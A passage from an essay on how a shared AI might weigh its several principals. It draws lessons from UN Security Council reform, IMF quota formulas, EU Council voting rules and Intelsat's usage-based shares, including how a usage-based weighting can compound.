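*The United Nations Security Council at 75* (Gupta, 2020) dates the current reform effort to 1993. In 1997 the General Assembly's president, Razali Ismail, proposed adding five permanent members without vetoes, but the plan never came to a vote. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly again carried the negotiations over to its next session, after seventeen cycles by the Indian ambassador's count.

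Disagreement among countries without permanent seats also obstructs reform of the UN Security Council. India, Brazil, Japan and Germany want more permanent seats. Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan, would rather have elected members with longer terms, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026) reports. *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, blames this group for the deadlock because it refuses a negotiating text until there is consensus, which can't be built without a text.

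Italy and Pakistan have no veto to protect, but they would lose influence relative to Germany and India. Principals who dislike an AI's current weights may likewise prefer those weights to any specific replacement. Supporters of reform also disagree with each other. In October 2026 India rejected permanent seats without vetoes as "second-class", according to the Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026).

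No formula determined which countries got permanent seats on the UN Security Council, so candidates had no inputs to inflate and pointed to their contributions instead. Japan still has no permanent seat, although in 2000 it paid about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, more than Britain, France, Russia and China together.

Indonesia is the only member to have withdrawn from the UN. It left in January 1965 after Malaysia took an elected seat on the Security Council, and President Sukarno began planning a rival organisation. Indonesia returned the next year, and the rival organisation was never established. Stronger states have stayed in the UN and acted without the Council, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts that invasion among the blows to the Council's standing. Fixed weights in a shared AI could survive in the same way, with the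 strongest principals doing their most important work on other systems.

### The IMF's formula and its reviews

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power, and guides how much it can borrow. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, set out the formula that has guided quotas since 2008:

calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

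Each variable is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the shares of large economies, and the IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

The formula only guides the negotiations, and actual quotas have moved a long way from it.

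| Member or group | Share under the formula | Actual quota share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.78% | 17.43% |
| China | 14.61% | 6.40% |
| Japan | 4.34% | 6.47% |
| Euro area and Britain | 22.07% | 26.48% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6.46% | 7.92% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.72% | 3.53% |

(Colodenco and colleagues' calculations from the IMF's 2024 data.)

China would gain most from applying the formula in full, while the poorest quarter of members would together lose 0.59 percentage points. The gap is therefore not simply between rich and poor countries.

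The current weights help to determine whether the weights can change, because changing quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has 16.5 per cent, enough to block any change alone. Under the formula, its voting power would fall to 13.99 per cent and it would lose that veto.

The last three reviews had very different results:

- The fourteenth, agreed in 2010, moved votes to China and other emerging economies. Reuters (2012) reported that it should have taken effect that October and would make China the third-largest voter. It took effect in January 2016, after the US Congress finally approved it.
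- The fifteenth ended in February 2020 with no increase in quotas.
- The sixteenth, in December 2023, raised every quota by 50 per cent. Since all quotas rose in proportion, nobody's share changed, although many countries had demanded a reallocation, as Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* notes.

Even the proportional increase has been delayed. Members had committed to consent by November 2024. In May 2026 the IMF extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress a month before that date.

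The governors had also set a June 2025 deadline for possible ways to realign the shares. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), which monitors the IMF, reported that the deadline had moved to spring 2026 and that the work had been reduced to a set of principles. The IMF (2026) published those principles in April. They call for shares that better reflect members' economic positions while avoiding "excessive change" in any single review. Like the smallest-adjustment rule from the previous section, they limit how far shares can move, but that rule also requires a change whenever a principal would otherwise leave, and the IMF's principles include no such requirement.

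### Fighting over the formula instead of the data

A country has little reason to change its economy to get a bigger quota, because the gain would be small and changing the formula is much easier. If it acquired an extra 1 per cent of the world's reserves, the expression in brackets would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, and its actual quota might not change.

Members have done this from the start. Colodenco and colleagues recount that in 1944 the variables and weights were chosen to fit shares that the major economies had already agreed on. In 2012, Reuters found European countries resisting changes to the formula. Members now argue about how to measure GDP, because purchasing-power figures favour most developing countries and market exchange rates favour most rich ones. They also argue about openness, which Colodenco and colleagues say counts some cross-border flows twice. Principals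 who write a formula for an AI's weights should expect similar disputes over definitions, even if nobody can falsify the data.

A link between contribution and influence can also lead members to refuse money. In GlobalCapital's *Asian countries call for more room at the IMF table*, a speaker named Weerasinghe says that emerging economies are willing to pay in more, but the United States and EU countries won't accept the money because their own shares would come under pressure. That is one side's account, though it fits the sixteenth review, which raised money without changing members' shares. The founders of a shared AI might similarly refuse extra hardware from a member if accepting it meant raising that member's weight.

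No major economy has left the IMF over its quota, but some have built alternatives. China launched its own development bank after the reform stalled, as International Intrigue's *Is the IMF ready for reform?* points out. The bank opened in January 2016, the same month the 2010 reform took effect. China has about 26 per cent of the votes there, and the most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

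That bank finances infrastructure and does not replace the IMF's emergency lending. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa also set up a $100 billion reserve fund, but a member can draw only 30 per cent of its limit without an IMF programme. The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that institutions adjust more readily when members have attractive alternatives. The IMF's slow reviews are consistent with this, since a country in a currency crisis has few other lenders.

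### From negotiated votes to population in the EU

EU governments used to negotiate a number of votes for each country. Under the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, Germany, France, Italy and Britain had 29 votes each, and Spain and Poland had 27 each. After the 2007 enlargement, a decision needed 255 of the 345 votes and a majority of member states. Any government could also ask for a check that the countries in favour had at least 62 per cent of the EU's population.

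Germany had more than twice as many people as Poland but only 7 per cent more votes in the Council of the European Union. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009, abolished these negotiated votes. Since November 2014, most decisions have needed the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A blocking minority must normally include at least four countries, so that three large ones can't block a decision on their own.

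Spain and Poland had blocked an earlier version of this rule in December 2003. In 2007 Poland proposed counting the square root of each country's population instead.

| Rule | Germany's weight ÷ Poland's |
|---|---|
| Treaty of Nice | 1.07 |
| Square root of population | 1.47 |
| Population | 2.16 |

The proposal suited Poland, but it also had a mathematical basis, which came from the British scientist Lionel Penrose. In a country with n voters who vote independently and at random, the chance that one person's vote decides a national election is roughly proportional to 1/√n. To give citizens everywhere equal influence over the Council, each country's voting power should therefore be proportional to √n. Real voters don't vote at random, which weakens the argument.

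Poland's prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, also argued that his country would have had 66 million people had it not been for the Second World War. He was trying to change the baseline for the weights. The other governments rejected both ideas but postponed the new rule until 2014, and until March 2017 any government could still ask for a vote under the old one. A delay may be a small concession that wins over a principal who will lose from a new rule, particularly one who cares much less about the future than the present.

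The formula has needed little negotiation since then. The Council updates the population figures every year, and a 2013 EU regulation defines which residents count. Governments had to settle how many votes Croatia would get when it joined in 2013, before the switch, but when Britain left in 2020, every remaining country's share of the population rose automatically.

Population is hard to manipulate, which makes it a good input, but it doesn't measure what members contribute. Germany pays more into the EU budget than it receives, and Poland has long received more than it pays. The governments settled contributions through the budget, so the voting formula didn't have to account for them.

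Britain left for many reasons, and its voting weight was at most a small one. A more relevant case is France's earlier boycott of the Council, from July 1965 to January 1966, which was partly meant to resist a planned move to more majority voting. France came back after the other members accepted that talks should continue when a country's very important interests were at stake. This gave France an informal veto that its voting weight did not reflect.

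The Soviet Union had also boycotted the Security Council in 1950, to protest Taiwan's hold on China's seat. The Council kept meeting and, without a Soviet veto, recommended military help for South Korea. France's boycott worked better because the Community could do little without France. As in the wage negotiations discussed earlier, a party's leverage depended on what happened while the dispute lasted. If an AI keeps running during a boycott, its principals have less reason to stage one.

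### Intelsat's annual recalculation

The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave Comsat, an American company, a 61 per cent share. New members could take up to 17 per cent between them, reducing everyone else's share in proportion. Comsat's share therefore could not fall below 0.83 × 61 = 50.6 per cent.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), a permanent treaty, replaced these arrangements on 12 February 1973. From then on, each member's investment share was recalculated every year to match its share of the network's total use, and its vote on the Board of Governors matched its investment share. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

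Suppose A and B use the network equally and it is worth $100 million, so each has invested $50 million. A's traffic then doubles while B's stays the same. A now accounts for two thirds of the use, so it must own two thirds of the network. It pays B about $16.7 million for the additional share and gets more votes.

Intelsat's members had less reason to exaggerate than the principals of an AI that uses fixed weights and believes what they tell it. To look like a heavier user, a member had to pay for more traffic and then invest more capital. This did not fully deter exaggeration, because Intelsat paid a return on investment and a member with spare money might have welcomed a larger share. Small users had little say on the Board, although every government had one vote in a separate assembly.

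The votes also changed with use, without a new treaty each time. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s. At the IMF, a much smaller shift took effect more than five years after it was agreed.

Intelsat faced competitors even though its members' shares were accurate. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. European and Arab states set up regional systems later in the decade, although the treaty required members to consult Intelsat first so that separate systems wouldn't cause it significant economic harm. In 1984 the United States decided to allow private American competitors, and Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001. New undersea cables and American competition policy probably explain most of this, but the United States also had less to lose by admitting rivals because its share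 had fallen from 61 per cent to a quarter.

Some AI governance researchers suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They think it fits better than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI would be used mainly for commerce. They also argue that the United States and its allies gained more through Intelsat than the United States could have achieved alone. Its temporary first agreement is also attractive because it let the founders start quickly and negotiate permanent terms once they knew more about the technology.

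The annual recalculation would be harder to copy in a shared AI. Intelsat's members decided how much traffic to send, but a shared AI may decide how much computing each principal gets. If the AI also sets each year's weights equal to the previous year's shares of use, a small advantage grows quickly. In the computing example, starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A 69 per cent of the machine in the first year. With weights of 0.69 and 0.31, A gets 84 per cent in the second year and 96 per cent in the third, although neither principal's needs have changed.

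Principals could avoid this by basing the weights on what each of them pays for at a set price, as Intelsat did. They would also need to cap each principal's weight, as Intelsat did at 40 per cent, because a rich principal can have AI agents generate as much paid work as it likes, whereas a telephone company needed customers who wanted to make calls.
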